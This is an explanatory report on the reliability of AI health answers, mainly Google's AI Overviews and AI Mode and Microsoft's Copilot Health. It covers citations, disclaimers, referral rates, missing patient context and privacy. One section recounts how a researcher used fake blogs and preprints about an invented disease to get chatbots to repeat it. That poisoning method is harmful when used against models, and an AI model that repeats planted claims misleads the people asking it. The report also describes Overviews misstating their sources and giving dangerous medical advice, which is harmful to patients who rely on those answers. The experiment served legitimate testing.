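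The researchers found the low share concerning, but they acknowledge that nobody has established which searches call for a cue. One question in their sample was how to bring up a newborn baby, and a line about consulting a doctor would add little to that answer. Another was whether a pregnant woman can take Alka-Seltzer, which contains aspirin, and there a cue could prevent harm. The right share is therefore well below 100%, but nobody knows whether 11% is close to it. Cues were more common in answers to the rewritten safety questions. Depending on the wording, 13% to 21% of those answers had an explicit cue, compared with at most 9% for any type of question in the rest of the sample.

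In a fair test, experts decide in advance which questions call for a referral and then count the misses. *Google Search*, from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, comes close to this for mental health. The nonprofit tested Google from May to July 2026 with accounts set up as an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Its testers identified 214 prompts for each product in which the user disclosed clear symptoms, dangerous behavior or an acute crisis. AI Overviews supplied a helpline or a medical referral for 58% of them and AI Mode for 77%. For suicidal thoughts, AI Mode reached 96%, while Overviews responded to 71% of explicit statements and about half of indirect ones. Google makes both products, so the limits of the technology probably don't explain the gap.

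The tests also show that falling back to links can go wrong. When a tester told AI Mode about feeling like a burden to the family, it returned only a list of links, including forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. In other cases, the referral was to an eating-disorder helpline that has been disconnected since 2023. An operator that withholds an answer in a crisis therefore needs to offer something specific instead, and someone has to check that the phone number still works.

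Common Sense Media chose its prompts to probe for failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary searches, and Google told the organization that it has since changed some of the responses. The organization also argues that offering crisis support to someone who doesn't need it does no harm, which is a good reason to err heavily on the side of referral. This reason is weaker for a mild rash, where a needless "see a doctor" can lose someone a day's pay and take an appointment that another patient needed. A 2026 audit against doctors' criteria, covered in a later section, is better evidence on physical emergencies.

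### Where the disclaimer goes

A disclaimer is a general notice that any of a product's answers may be wrong, while a safeguard cue applies to a single answer. In February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*) that Google showed no disclaimer when people first saw medical advice in an Overview. According to the version in the Irish Examiner, the notice appeared only after the reader pressed "Show more", at the end of the expanded text and in smaller, lighter type. It included "For medical advice or a diagnosis, consult a professional" and a warning that AI responses may include mistakes.

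The experts Gregory interviewed wanted the disclaimer moved. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-computer interaction at MIT, argued that a disclaimer interrupts people's automatic trust and makes them read more critically. Sonali Sharma of Stanford University said that a summary that looks complete at the top of the page discourages people from pressing "Show more", which they must do to see the disclaimer. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan asked for the disclaimer to be the first thing people see, in the same size type as the rest of the text.

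Google did not dispute the notice's placement or appearance. A spokesperson told the Guardian it was "inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional medical advice", because Overviews frequently do so in the text itself "when appropriate". Google gave no count and did not define "appropriate". The pregnancy audit, ten months earlier, had found cues in 11% of Overviews. Whether that is "frequently" depends on which answers need a cue, which Google did not specify. Common Sense Media counted only prompts that clearly warranted a referral, and in its tests a few months after Google's reply, Overviews gave one 58% of the time.

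The critics are surely right about the position, since most readers never reach the warning. It is less certain how much a better position would help, because the case for it rests on the experts' judgment, and none of them cited a trial that compared positions. An identical notice on every health answer also doesn't help readers tell the feta answer from the baby acne answer, and people who search often would probably learn to skip it. A cue written for the question can name the reason for caution and who to ask, for example a pharmacist if the reader takes blood pressure tablets. An operator has reason to both move the notice and add cues. Google could move the notice immediately, but good cues depend on the model recognizing which answers need them.

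Microsoft says it explicitly notifies people who use Bing's generative features that they are dealing with an AI system, and advises them to check the source pages.

Google has kept changing its page layout since the Guardian's report. Since August 2026, some Overviews on desktop computers have opened at full length. If the notice is still at the bottom, readers would no longer have to click to reach it, but they would still have to scroll. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that some desktop results no longer carried the words "AI Overview", so they had no heading to show that a machine had written the answer. The mobile versions still had the label.

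## Finding sources and writing an answer from them

To answer a health question, the software searches the web, selects results, writes a text from them and links its statements to sources. Google publishes only an outline of how this works. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the company's account, a custom Gemini model writes the answer alongside Google's ordinary ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Researchers mostly have to infer the rest by comparing finished answers with the pages they link to.

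### From a question to a few passages

The software first splits the question into narrower searches, a step called query fan-out, and these searches limit what the model has to work from. For "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets", it might look up whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure and which painkillers are safer, but run no search about the kidneys. The kidney warning would then reach the model only if a page from another search mentioned it. An auditor who sees only the answer and its links can't tell whether the software never searched for the warning or the model received it and left it out.

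The software then has to pull the useful parts out of long web pages. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers' program downloaded each page that a search engine returned, converted it to plain text and cut it into passages. A second program scored each passage for how well it matched the question. The researchers could then give the highest-scoring passages to a language model along with the question. Commercial systems are surely more elaborate, but any system that takes passages from pages also has to choose which ones to use.

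Caveats can be lost when a page is split into passages. Suppose a pharmacy's page says in its second paragraph that most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days, and in its sixth that people on water tablets should ask a pharmacist first. The second paragraph matches a search about taking ibuprofen better, so the model may never receive the sixth. Even if the page is good and the answer reflects the passage accurately, a reader on water tablets would then miss the advice to ask a pharmacist.

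### Which pages get cited

*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu and colleagues, is the broadest study of the sources Overviews cite. For each of the 7,583 Overviews they collected in March and April 2026, they recorded the cited pages and every other link on the first page of results. The median Overview cited eight pages, and the median health Overview cited 11. On average, 25% of the cited websites were among the top five results for the same search, and 30% did not appear on the first page. Fan-out probably explains some of this, since a page that answers one of the narrower searches well doesn't have to rank highly for the original question.

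The cited sites were somewhat more credible than the others on the page. Xu and colleagues used an existing score, from 0 to 1, that combines expert and public ratings of news websites. Cited sites averaged 0.73 and first-page sites 0.65, and for health searches the averages were 0.74 and 0.67. Cited pages that did not appear on the first page scored slightly higher than those that did. The score was built for news, so it is only a rough guide to the credibility of medical pages, and it covered only 509 of the 839 pages that health Overviews cited.

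A study of German searches had less favorable results. SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking how websites perform in search, ran 50,807 health searches from Berlin in December 2025. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) reports that Overviews appeared for more than 82% of these searches and contained 465,823 citations. YouTube was the most cited site.

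| Site | What it is | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Video platform that anyone can post to, owned by Google's parent company | 20,621 | 4.43% |
| NDR | Public broadcaster | 14,158 | 3.04% |
| MSD Manuals | Medical reference, known in the US as the Merck Manuals | 9,711 | 2.08% |
| NetDoktor | Consumer health site with articles reviewed by doctors | 7,519 | 1.61% |
| Praktischer Arzt | Job site for doctors that also publishes health articles | 7,145 | 1.53% |

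YouTube ranked only 11th among the ordinary links for the same searches. SE Ranking sorted all citations by type of organization and put 34% in a more reliable group, which included hospitals, health insurers, medical charities and pharmacies. The other 66% went to sites that it judged to lack formal safeguards for medical accuracy.

Google objected to both findings. It told the Guardian that Overviews favor high-quality content from reputable sources whatever the format, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. Particle.news' *Study Says YouTube Leads Sources in Google’s AI Health Summaries* reports that Google also said the study misclassified trustworthy sources, and noted that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels such as hospitals and clinics. That number comes from SE Ranking's own report, which warns that those 25 videos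 account for less than 1% of the YouTube links. They are a poor sample of the rest, because videos cited in many Overviews are more likely to come from hospitals than videos cited only once.

Google has a better case on the classification. SE Ranking's reliable group includes online pharmacies, which sell the products people ask about, but none of the study's categories fits a public broadcaster like NDR. The report also puts German government institutions at 0.39% of citations, although its other figures imply that the government's health portal alone received about 1.25%, so the study must have counted the portal under another heading. The report gives YouTube 3.5 times as many citations as NetDoktor, but the counts in its table give a ratio of 2.7. SE Ranking also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends its tools to publishers who want to appear in AI answers. The raw counts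 are useful, but the "two-thirds unreliable" headline depends heavily on debatable labels.

The American and German data on YouTube and social media seem to conflict, but they compare Overviews with different sets of links. Xu and colleagues found that sites where anyone can post, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, made up 11% of the citations in health Overviews and 21% of the links on the same pages. They counted about 40 links per results page, so they must have included much more than the usual ten results, whereas SE Ranking left out video boxes and other special features. YouTube therefore makes up a larger share of Overview citations than of ordinary links, but sites where anyone can post make up a smaller share of Overview citations than of all the links on the page.

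YouTube's lead appears to extend beyond Germany. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reported in late November that YouTube was the most-cited site in Overviews on all subjects, using data from the marketing software company Semrush. In May 2026, Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, found it ahead of the Mayo Clinic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization for US health searches. The site's name reveals little about the quality of a source. In their count of channels, which covered English-language searches in several countries, Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group, came first with 53 citations, and The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel with no health credentials, had 20.

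Zha and Chang also measured how the country and language of a search change its sources. They ran searches in English from eight countries and counted the citations with each country's web ending, such as .uk. These made up 41% of citations in the United Kingdom, 8.5% in Norway, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. The figures probably understate local sources, since a Nigerian hospital may use a .com address. The effect of language is clearer, because the same searches produced many more local sources in the local language. In South Korea, switching from English to Korean raised the local share from 2.7% to 36.4%. An American page may recommend a medicine under a name that Nigerian pharmacies don't use, or give an emergency number that doesn't work there, though a foreign page is fine for many questions, such as how a cold usually progresses.

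### Misreading a good page

The model then condenses the passages. Across all subjects, Xu and colleagues found a median of 12 factual claims and eight cited pages in an Overview, or about one and a half claims per page. The model therefore leaves out nearly everything the pages contain, including most of their exceptions. This isn't a fault in itself, since readers want a short answer, but the model chooses what to leave out without knowing which exceptions apply to the reader.

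An AI-written answer can also misstate the page it cites. In Xu and colleagues' data, one Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while the cited text said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Search Engine Land reports that in another test, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which recorded his induction.

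Medical pages often contain details that a model could attach to the wrong group of patients. A page may give one dose for adults and another for children in adjacent lines, or describe a risk that applies only after 20 weeks of pregnancy. If the model pairs a correct number with the wrong group, every figure in the answer still appears on the page. Xu and colleagues had their checking software look for swapped values, so that a claim wouldn't pass just because its numbers appeared somewhere in the source.

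### Links that don't support the claim

A system can have the model mark which passage each sentence draws on as it writes, or it can add citations afterwards by matching finished sentences to similar pages. The second method is riskier, because a page can be about the same subject as a sentence without supporting it. Google has disclosed little about how its system adds citations. Many of its links contain a fragment of the source text, which makes the browser jump to the relevant sentence, so a reader can often check a claim within seconds. Checking a claim against a long video takes much longer, and Overviews cite YouTube more than any other site.

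Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to break each Overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages the Overview cited. The model gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Conflicting information from different sources | 1.4% |
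| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Nothing on the point | 7.0% |

The last three rows show that 11% of claims lacked proper support. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the software's labels and agreed with 98. They also found that the software had missed about one in six of the facts in the Overviews but rarely added facts that weren't there.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers could not collect text from YouTube or social media, so claims that came from those sites would look unsupported. If all the unsupported claims in Overviews that cited those sites came from them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them.

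Health did best of the 19 subjects, with 94.8% of claims supported, but that still leaves many answers with at least one unsupported claim. If an Overview contains 13 claims and each independently has a 94.8% chance of being supported, all 13 will be supported about half the time (0.948¹³ ≈ 0.50). The real share of fully supported health answers is probably higher, because unsupported claims tend to occur in the same answers. Across all subjects, the same calculation predicts that 22% of Overviews would be fully supported, but the researchers found 42%.

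The health figure also rests on only 74 Overviews about trending topics, and the researchers told the software to skip advice and recommendations, a gap that matters more in medicine than in sports. The software would check "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" but not "take it for no more than three days", although a reader is more likely to act on the second sentence. In an audit that used doctors' marking criteria, one Overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the cited statements across that audit.

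Better sources don't seem to solve this. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the credibility of an Overview's sources and the share of its claims that had support. A better model may not solve it either. The New York Times commissioned Oumi, an AI company, to run the same 4,326 factual questions through Google in October 2025 and February 2026, before and after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. So about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October (0.85 × 0.63), compared with about 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44). This may be because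 the newer model more often answers correctly from its training and links to pages that cover only part of the answer.

Google told Ortiz that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors and didn't reflect real searches. The questions were indeed unusual, as OpenAI had chosen them partly because older models got them wrong, and they weren't specifically about health. The complaint about grading also has some merit. When Agnoli and colleagues compared Oumi's classifier with human checkers, most disagreements were over statements that the people considered supported and the classifier did not. Such a bias would make both of Oumi's figures too high, but it wouldn't easily explain why one was so much higher than the other.

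### Do retrieved pages make answers more accurate?

In *npj Digital Medicine*, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues compared search engines, language models working alone, and models that received search results. They used 150 yes-or-no health questions with established answers, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. The models included several versions of GPT-3, the original ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 3. These models are now old and their scores are outdated, but the comparison shows how retrieval can improve answers or make them worse.

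The researchers looked at the top 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the correct answer, and most of the rest gave no clear answer. Of all the results that gave a clear answer, 10% to 15% were wrong. The researchers also simulated one user who stopped at the first page with a clear answer and another who kept reading until three pages had given one, then took the majority view. The second user read about three times as many pages but did not make better decisions.

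On their own, the models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, though the wording of the instructions greatly affected their accuracy. The researchers then gave five of them passages from Google's top results. The weakest gained the most, with an early GPT-3 model going from 36% correct to more than 70% on one set of 50 questions, close to the scores of far larger models. But on questions about COVID-19, four of the five got worse. Few of the differences were statistically significant because each set had so few questions.

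The quality of the passages made the biggest difference. In a further test, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave the models three passages at once. They report that the models hardly ever failed when all three were correct, and that accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong. A model that would have answered correctly by itself can therefore give a wrong answer because of what the search engine found. Today's models may resist bad passages better, but they still depend on retrieved passages for anything that has happened since their training.

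In this study, retrieval couldn't help most on the questions where the models knew least, because the search results were also poor there. On the few questions that every model got wrong, only 4% to 23% of the top ten search results were correct, depending on the question set, compared with 50% to 60% across all questions. One model error was to suggest that evening primrose oil may help eczema, which contradicts the clinical evidence. Many people who sell or take the oil believe it helps, and models are trained on the kind of pages that repeat this claim.

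### When there are few good pages

For a common question, such as how to treat a fever, a search engine can choose from thousands of pages, many of them good. For a rare disease, a new supplement or a rumor that began last week, there may be a dozen, most of them written by people with something to sell. Ranking puts the best of these first, but even the best may be poor. There may also be no page that contradicts a false claim, because doctors rarely publish pages denying claims that few people have heard of.

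Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, showed that a few blog posts and two fake studies led chatbots to present an invented disease as real. In 2024 her team made up bixonimania, a skin condition of the eyelids supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. She mentioned it in the blog posts, and the team uploaded the studies to a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before other scientists have reviewed them. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* recounts Nature's report on the results. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that repeated the false information.

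The papers contained many signs that they were fake. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that the lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser", that the university and its city did not exist, that the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A person who read a page would probably have noticed. Software can collect passages about eyelids and screens without collecting the acknowledgements, which may be part of why the jokes didn't stop chatbots from treating the disease as real.

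The chatbots' answers also depended on how a person asked. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, they first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. Someone who typed the name would not have seen the ordinary causes first, because the only pages containing that word were the fake ones.

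The false information could have come through training or through live search. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training, since developers build their models partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But she also noticed the chatbots picking up the blogs and preprints almost at once. Search can do that within days, while training a new model takes much longer. The route makes no difference to a person with sore eyes, but it affects how an operator can fix the problem. A company can drop a bad page from its search index the same day, but a claim learned in training stays in the model until the company retrains it or adds a filter.

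A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave the chatbots a respectable source. Both fake studies have since been removed from the preprint server. Searching for the name now probably turns up articles about the hoax, so the test wouldn't work a second time. A company that invented a condition to sell a cure would leave out the jokes and choose a more plausible condition.

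An operator's main defense is to show no summary when the sources are thin, as Google says it tries to do. Zha and Chang's results fit that policy but don't prove that Google follows it. Google showed an Overview for about 90% of their searches on common conditions and about 42% of those on traditional Chinese medicine, where the evidence is often weak or disputed. Counting pages wouldn't have been enough to catch bixonimania, because several blogs and preprints described it. The system would have had to detect that they all led back to the same few people.

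### Drug advertising beside the answer

In October 2026 Google began testing ads for medicines, including prescription drugs, in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, quotes Google's statement to the trade magazine Adweek that it had expanded an existing test of text and shopping ads "to include certain pharmaceutical products". The test covers only the United States, one of the few countries that let companies advertise prescription drugs to the public. The ads appear in sections labeled "Sponsored". Google told Schwartz that its rules on drug advertising had not changed. Schwartz looked for the ads and found none, so the test may be small.

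A few months earlier, in the spring, Xu and colleagues found sponsored search ads on only 2% of pages with an Overview, and none inside the Overview itself, though trending searches attract fewer advertisers than shopping searches. Health Overviews were already linked to advertising indirectly, since at least 28% of the pages they cited carried display ads.

Nothing in Google's statement suggests that an advertiser can change the text of an answer, but readers may connect the ad with the answer. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets could see an answer that advises a different painkiller, and beside it an ad for one. With ordinary links, a reader can compare the advertiser's page with several others. Here the ad sits next to a single text that already looks like a conclusion, and only the "Sponsored" label separates them. In the same month, some desktop Overviews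 were missing the heading that identifies them as AI, so a labeled ad could have appeared beside an unlabeled answer.

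## Answering without knowing the patient

A chatbot can summarize good pages faithfully and still give the reader wrong advice, because the pages describe people in general and a short query rarely shows how the reader differs. Clinicians get this information by asking for clinical context, the facts about a person that can change the advice, such as age, sex, pregnancy, other illnesses, medicines and how the symptoms have changed.

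### What a clinician asks first

A pharmacist who hears "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets" will normally ask which tablets, because the risk to the kidneys is higher with some, especially a water tablet together with an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure medicine. The pharmacist will also want to know the person's age, whether they have kidney disease or have ever had a stomach ulcer, whether they could be pregnant, and what else they take, since ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause bleeding. If the ibuprofen is for back pain, the pharmacist will need to ask about that too, because back pain with numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine is an emergency.

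A patient's age, kidney function and current medicines can each change the answer. "A few days of ibuprofen is fine with most blood pressure tablets" is reasonable advice for a healthy 45-year-old on a single tablet, but bad advice for an 80-year-old with weak kidneys on a water tablet. The word "most" makes the sentence true, but the advice helps only readers who know whether they are an exception.

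Test results and measurements also need context. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), an early version of a study by Google researchers, gives the example "Is a blood pressure of 137 over 83 fine?" American guidelines class that reading as high blood pressure, while British ones set the threshold at 140 over 90. A doctor might be pleased with it in a patient who measured 165 last month, but want it lower in someone with diabetes and kidney disease.

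Clinicians can also reach a large proportion of diagnoses by interviewing the patient, according to *SymptomAI*, a Google Research project (Breda and Sunshine, 2026). People can type what they would tell a clinician into a search box, but they often don't know which facts matter.

### The Guardian's cases

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health information in AI Overviews. Its reporters ran medical searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*.

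*Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk* (Irish Examiner) describes an AI Overview for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". It gave masses of numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A liver function test is a group of blood tests, and laboratories use different ranges. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said readers could easily miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for their test. The Overview also did not mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage (British Liver Trust, 2026), so someone who feels well and finds their number in the "normal" range may skip a follow-up appointment.

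According to TechBriefly (2026), Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the searches and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. Even if every number in the list was accurate, that doesn't answer Hebditch's complaint about what the list left out. Google still withdrew the Overviews for two of the liver searches.

In an Overview on pancreatic cancer, Google advised patients to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect". She explained in Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) that patients who followed the advice might not take in enough calories, and then be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or potentially life-saving surgery. The advice looks sensible because doctors tell many people to eat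 less fat, and because the disease often leaves the pancreas unable to make enough of the enzymes that digest fat. Doctors usually prescribe these enzymes as capsules so that patients can keep eating well. A follow-up question would not have prevented the mistake, because Google's software already had the most important fact about the reader, the diagnosis.

An Overview on vaginal cancer listed the Pap test, or cervical smear, as a test for the disease. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the Eve Appeal cancer charity, called that "completely wrong information", since the test screens for cervical cancer. The error would mislead any reader, but it is most dangerous for a woman with unusual bleeding whose smear was clear last year, because she may conclude that her doctor has already ruled out vaginal cancer.

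Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said that some Overviews on conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice", and that some could lead people to avoid seeking help. In a separate Guardian article, Mind's Rosie Weatherley wrote that she and her colleagues tried searches that people with mental health problems tend to use. Within two minutes, one Overview had presented starvation as healthy and another had blamed mental health problems on chemical imbalances in the brain, a theory that most researchers now consider far too simple. The starvation answer may have drawn on pages recommending short fasts. Many healthy adults can fast for a day without much risk, but a person with anorexia could take the same passage as encouragement.

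Google responded that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the Overviews linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of Overviews are factual and helpful. When the Guardian asked why the cancer and mental health Overviews were still up after the liver ones had gone, Google again pointed to the sources and the advice to see an expert.

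The point about screenshots is partly fair, since an Overview may add a qualification lower down, but a reader who doesn't press "Show more" also sees an incomplete answer. Repeating the searches wouldn't settle this, because the Guardian found that the same search could produce a different summary at another time. The links to reputable sources are a weaker defense, because a good page on healthy eating for the general public is the wrong source for someone with pancreatic cancer. A handful of examples can't show how common such errors are, though, and Google may be right that they are rare.

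### What "your result is normal" leaves out

Even when the laboratory's own range is used, a normal result can be much more reassuring for one person than for another, depending on how likely the disease was before the test. Suppose a hypothetical test detects 80% of people who have a disease and gives a normal result for 90% of people who don't.

Suppose 1,000 people with a prior risk of 1% take the test, perhaps at a routine check-up. Ten of them have the disease, and the test misses two. Of the 990 healthy people, 891 get a normal result. So 893 people get a normal result and two of them are ill, which means someone with a normal result has about a 0.2% chance of being ill.

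In another group of 1,000 people, the prior risk is 30%, perhaps because they have symptoms and a family history. The test misses 60 of the 300 who have the disease, and 630 of the 700 healthy people get a normal result. So 60 of the 690 people with normal results are ill, or about 8.7%. That is nearly 40 times the risk in the first group after the same test result.

If *p* is the prior risk, the chance of disease after a normal result is 0.2*p* ÷ (0.2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)). A similar calculation gives the chance after an abnormal result.

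| Risk before the test | Risk after a normal result | Risk after an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 77% |

Someone in the high-risk group with a normal result is more likely to be ill (8.7%) than someone in the low-risk group with an abnormal result (7.5%). A search engine given only the result would reassure the person who is more likely to be ill and alarm the other.

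The doctor who ordered the test usually has a rough idea of the patient's risk before the test, since that risk was often the reason for ordering it. If the risk is high, the doctor may order a different test after a normal result. A patient can't tell this from the words "your result is normal."

### Asking the reader

A chatbot can ask for the missing facts before it answers. Google has long included follow-up questions in AI Mode, and in late November 2026 it was testing a version in which people choose their replies from a list (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*). The test was not specific to health. For the ibuprofen question, a list that included "kidney disease", "stomach ulcer" and "water tablets" would remind people of facts they might not think to type. But people whose condition isn't on the list could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

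The software then has to decide when it has asked enough. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they built a health coach, described in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, the final version of the Google study, published in Nature in October. In pilot tests with a single set of instructions, the model tended either to give advice too early or to keep asking questions and never give any. The researchers added a separate module that decides when to give advice and checks with the user that it has enough context.

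Every question takes up all readers' time but helps only those whose answer it changes. If a question takes 15 seconds, 1,000 readers spend 250 minutes on it in total. If their replies change the advice for 20 of them, the question is worth asking as long as avoiding the harm is worth more than 12.5 minutes to each of those 20. Asking about kidney disease before giving advice on ibuprofen is clearly worthwhile, but asking someone's age before saying how long a cold lasts probably isn't. Some people will also give up partway through the questions and take the painkiller anyway.

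Clinics are beginning to produce evidence that a language model can take a medical history safely. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced results for AMIE, a Google research system, in a primary care clinic. Google Research had described the aim as taking patients' histories before a visit and flagging urgent symptoms. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

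No stops in 98 chats is encouraging, but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a search engine that handles millions of health questions a day would have a very large number of unsafe conversations. The study also took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was paid for by Google's parent company. Its patients had a physician watching, unlike people who use AI Mode at home.

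Asking good questions doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Heydari and colleagues tested one part of their system on 2,000 real cases in which people had described common symptoms. It listed the correct diagnosis first in 46.1% of them, 4.7 percentage points more than an earlier Google system. They used models from the Gemini 2 family, and newer models probably do better.

### Saying what the answer depends on

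An AI Overview can name the facts that would change its answer, which suits it better than asking a series of questions because it appears before any conversation has started. An Overview on ibuprofen could say that a few days' use is fine for many people, then add, "Ask a pharmacist first if you take a water tablet, have kidney disease or are over 65." That warning takes fewer than 20 words and doesn't require the reader to disclose anything.

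The same approach would have fixed much of what was wrong with the liver answer. "A normal result makes liver disease less likely but doesn't rule it out, so keep any follow-up appointment" is good advice for both the 1% group and the 30% group, so Google's software could add it without knowing which group the reader is in.

The disadvantage is that readers have to work out for themselves which exceptions apply to them. Early kidney disease causes few symptoms, so some people who have it would not realize that the warning was meant for them. Others know their tablets only by brand name or color. The list also has to stay short, because few people will read a dozen exceptions, and the model can include only exceptions it learned in training or retrieved. Even so, this is probably the best available remedy for an Overview. It takes little effort to provide, and it works for people who would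 never answer a questionnaire or share their records.

### Using personal records

A system that can read a person's medical records can look up many of these facts itself. Heydari and colleagues built a prototype that combines data from fitness trackers, blood tests and health questionnaires with web searches and medical databases. They tested it with data from a study of 1,165 volunteers.

Five clinicians rated summaries of 30 volunteers' health without knowing whether they came from this system's domain expert agent or an ordinary Gemini model. They rated 65% of the agent's summaries as useful or very useful, compared with 30% of the ordinary model's. Although the agent had each person's data, experts in a safety review judged that 15% of its summaries had potential for mild harm and 2% for moderate to severe harm. They judged that the other 83% had no or minimal potential for harm.

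These results don't show how much an answer improves when a system has the records, because the ordinary model seems to have had them too. In a separate test with 17 members of the public, the two systems grounded their answers in the person's data about equally well, so the agent's advantage probably came from how it used the information.

Access to data also doesn't ensure that a model detects when the data are insufficient. Heydari and colleagues asked another part of their system, the data science agent, to plan analyses for questions such as "am I getting more fit?" The agent scored 66.5% on checking that there was enough data to answer, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary model. A plan that skips this check can treat a patchy week of heart readings as a complete record.

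The system is a long way from use in a search engine. It took an average of 205 seconds to respond, compared with 36 seconds for a simpler system. The only medical records it used were blood tests. In the live trial of the whole system, 45 people talked to it using the data of volunteers with similar health profiles, so they were partly playing a role. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Experts rated the full system 17.1% above its rivals on average, while ordinary users rated it only 4.6% above them, which suggests that people are poor judges of the health advice they get.

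Microsoft already offers a product of this kind, Copilot Health. It opened a waiting list in March 2026, and US adults with certain Microsoft 365 subscriptions can now use a preview. According to Microsoft, they can save a short health profile and connect records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, data from over 50 types of wearable device, and laboratory results from a testing company called Function. Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers* describes a demonstration with invented data, in which a user named Margaret, who had diabetes and a history of high blood pressure, asked about her sleep. Copilot Health linked her lack of deep sleep to a possible increase in cardiovascular risk, then asked when the problem had begun.

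Records can be incomplete or belong to the wrong person. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* says the record network doesn't include every provider, so a medicine prescribed at a missing clinic might not appear. When someone asks on behalf of a child or parent, the account holder's records could make the answer worse. Mistakes can also last longer. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* says that, unlike one-off chatbot answers, a record-linked system's interpretations may persist over time, and patients may bring them to appointments. Physicians interviewed by the New York Times worried that such products would make people anxious about insignificant patterns and send them to the doctor needlessly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*.

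The main drawback is privacy. Microsoft promises not to train its models on Copilot Health data, use the data for advertising or sell it. Users can edit or delete their profile and disconnect a source. Microsoft keeps conversations for 18 months by default, so details from a disconnected record can remain in old chats until the user deletes them. HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of patient data, doesn't cover the product. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that consumer AI health platforms generally fall outside it. HIPAA requires hospitals to report breaches and to use no more data than necessary, while Copilot Health users rely much more on Microsoft's own policies.

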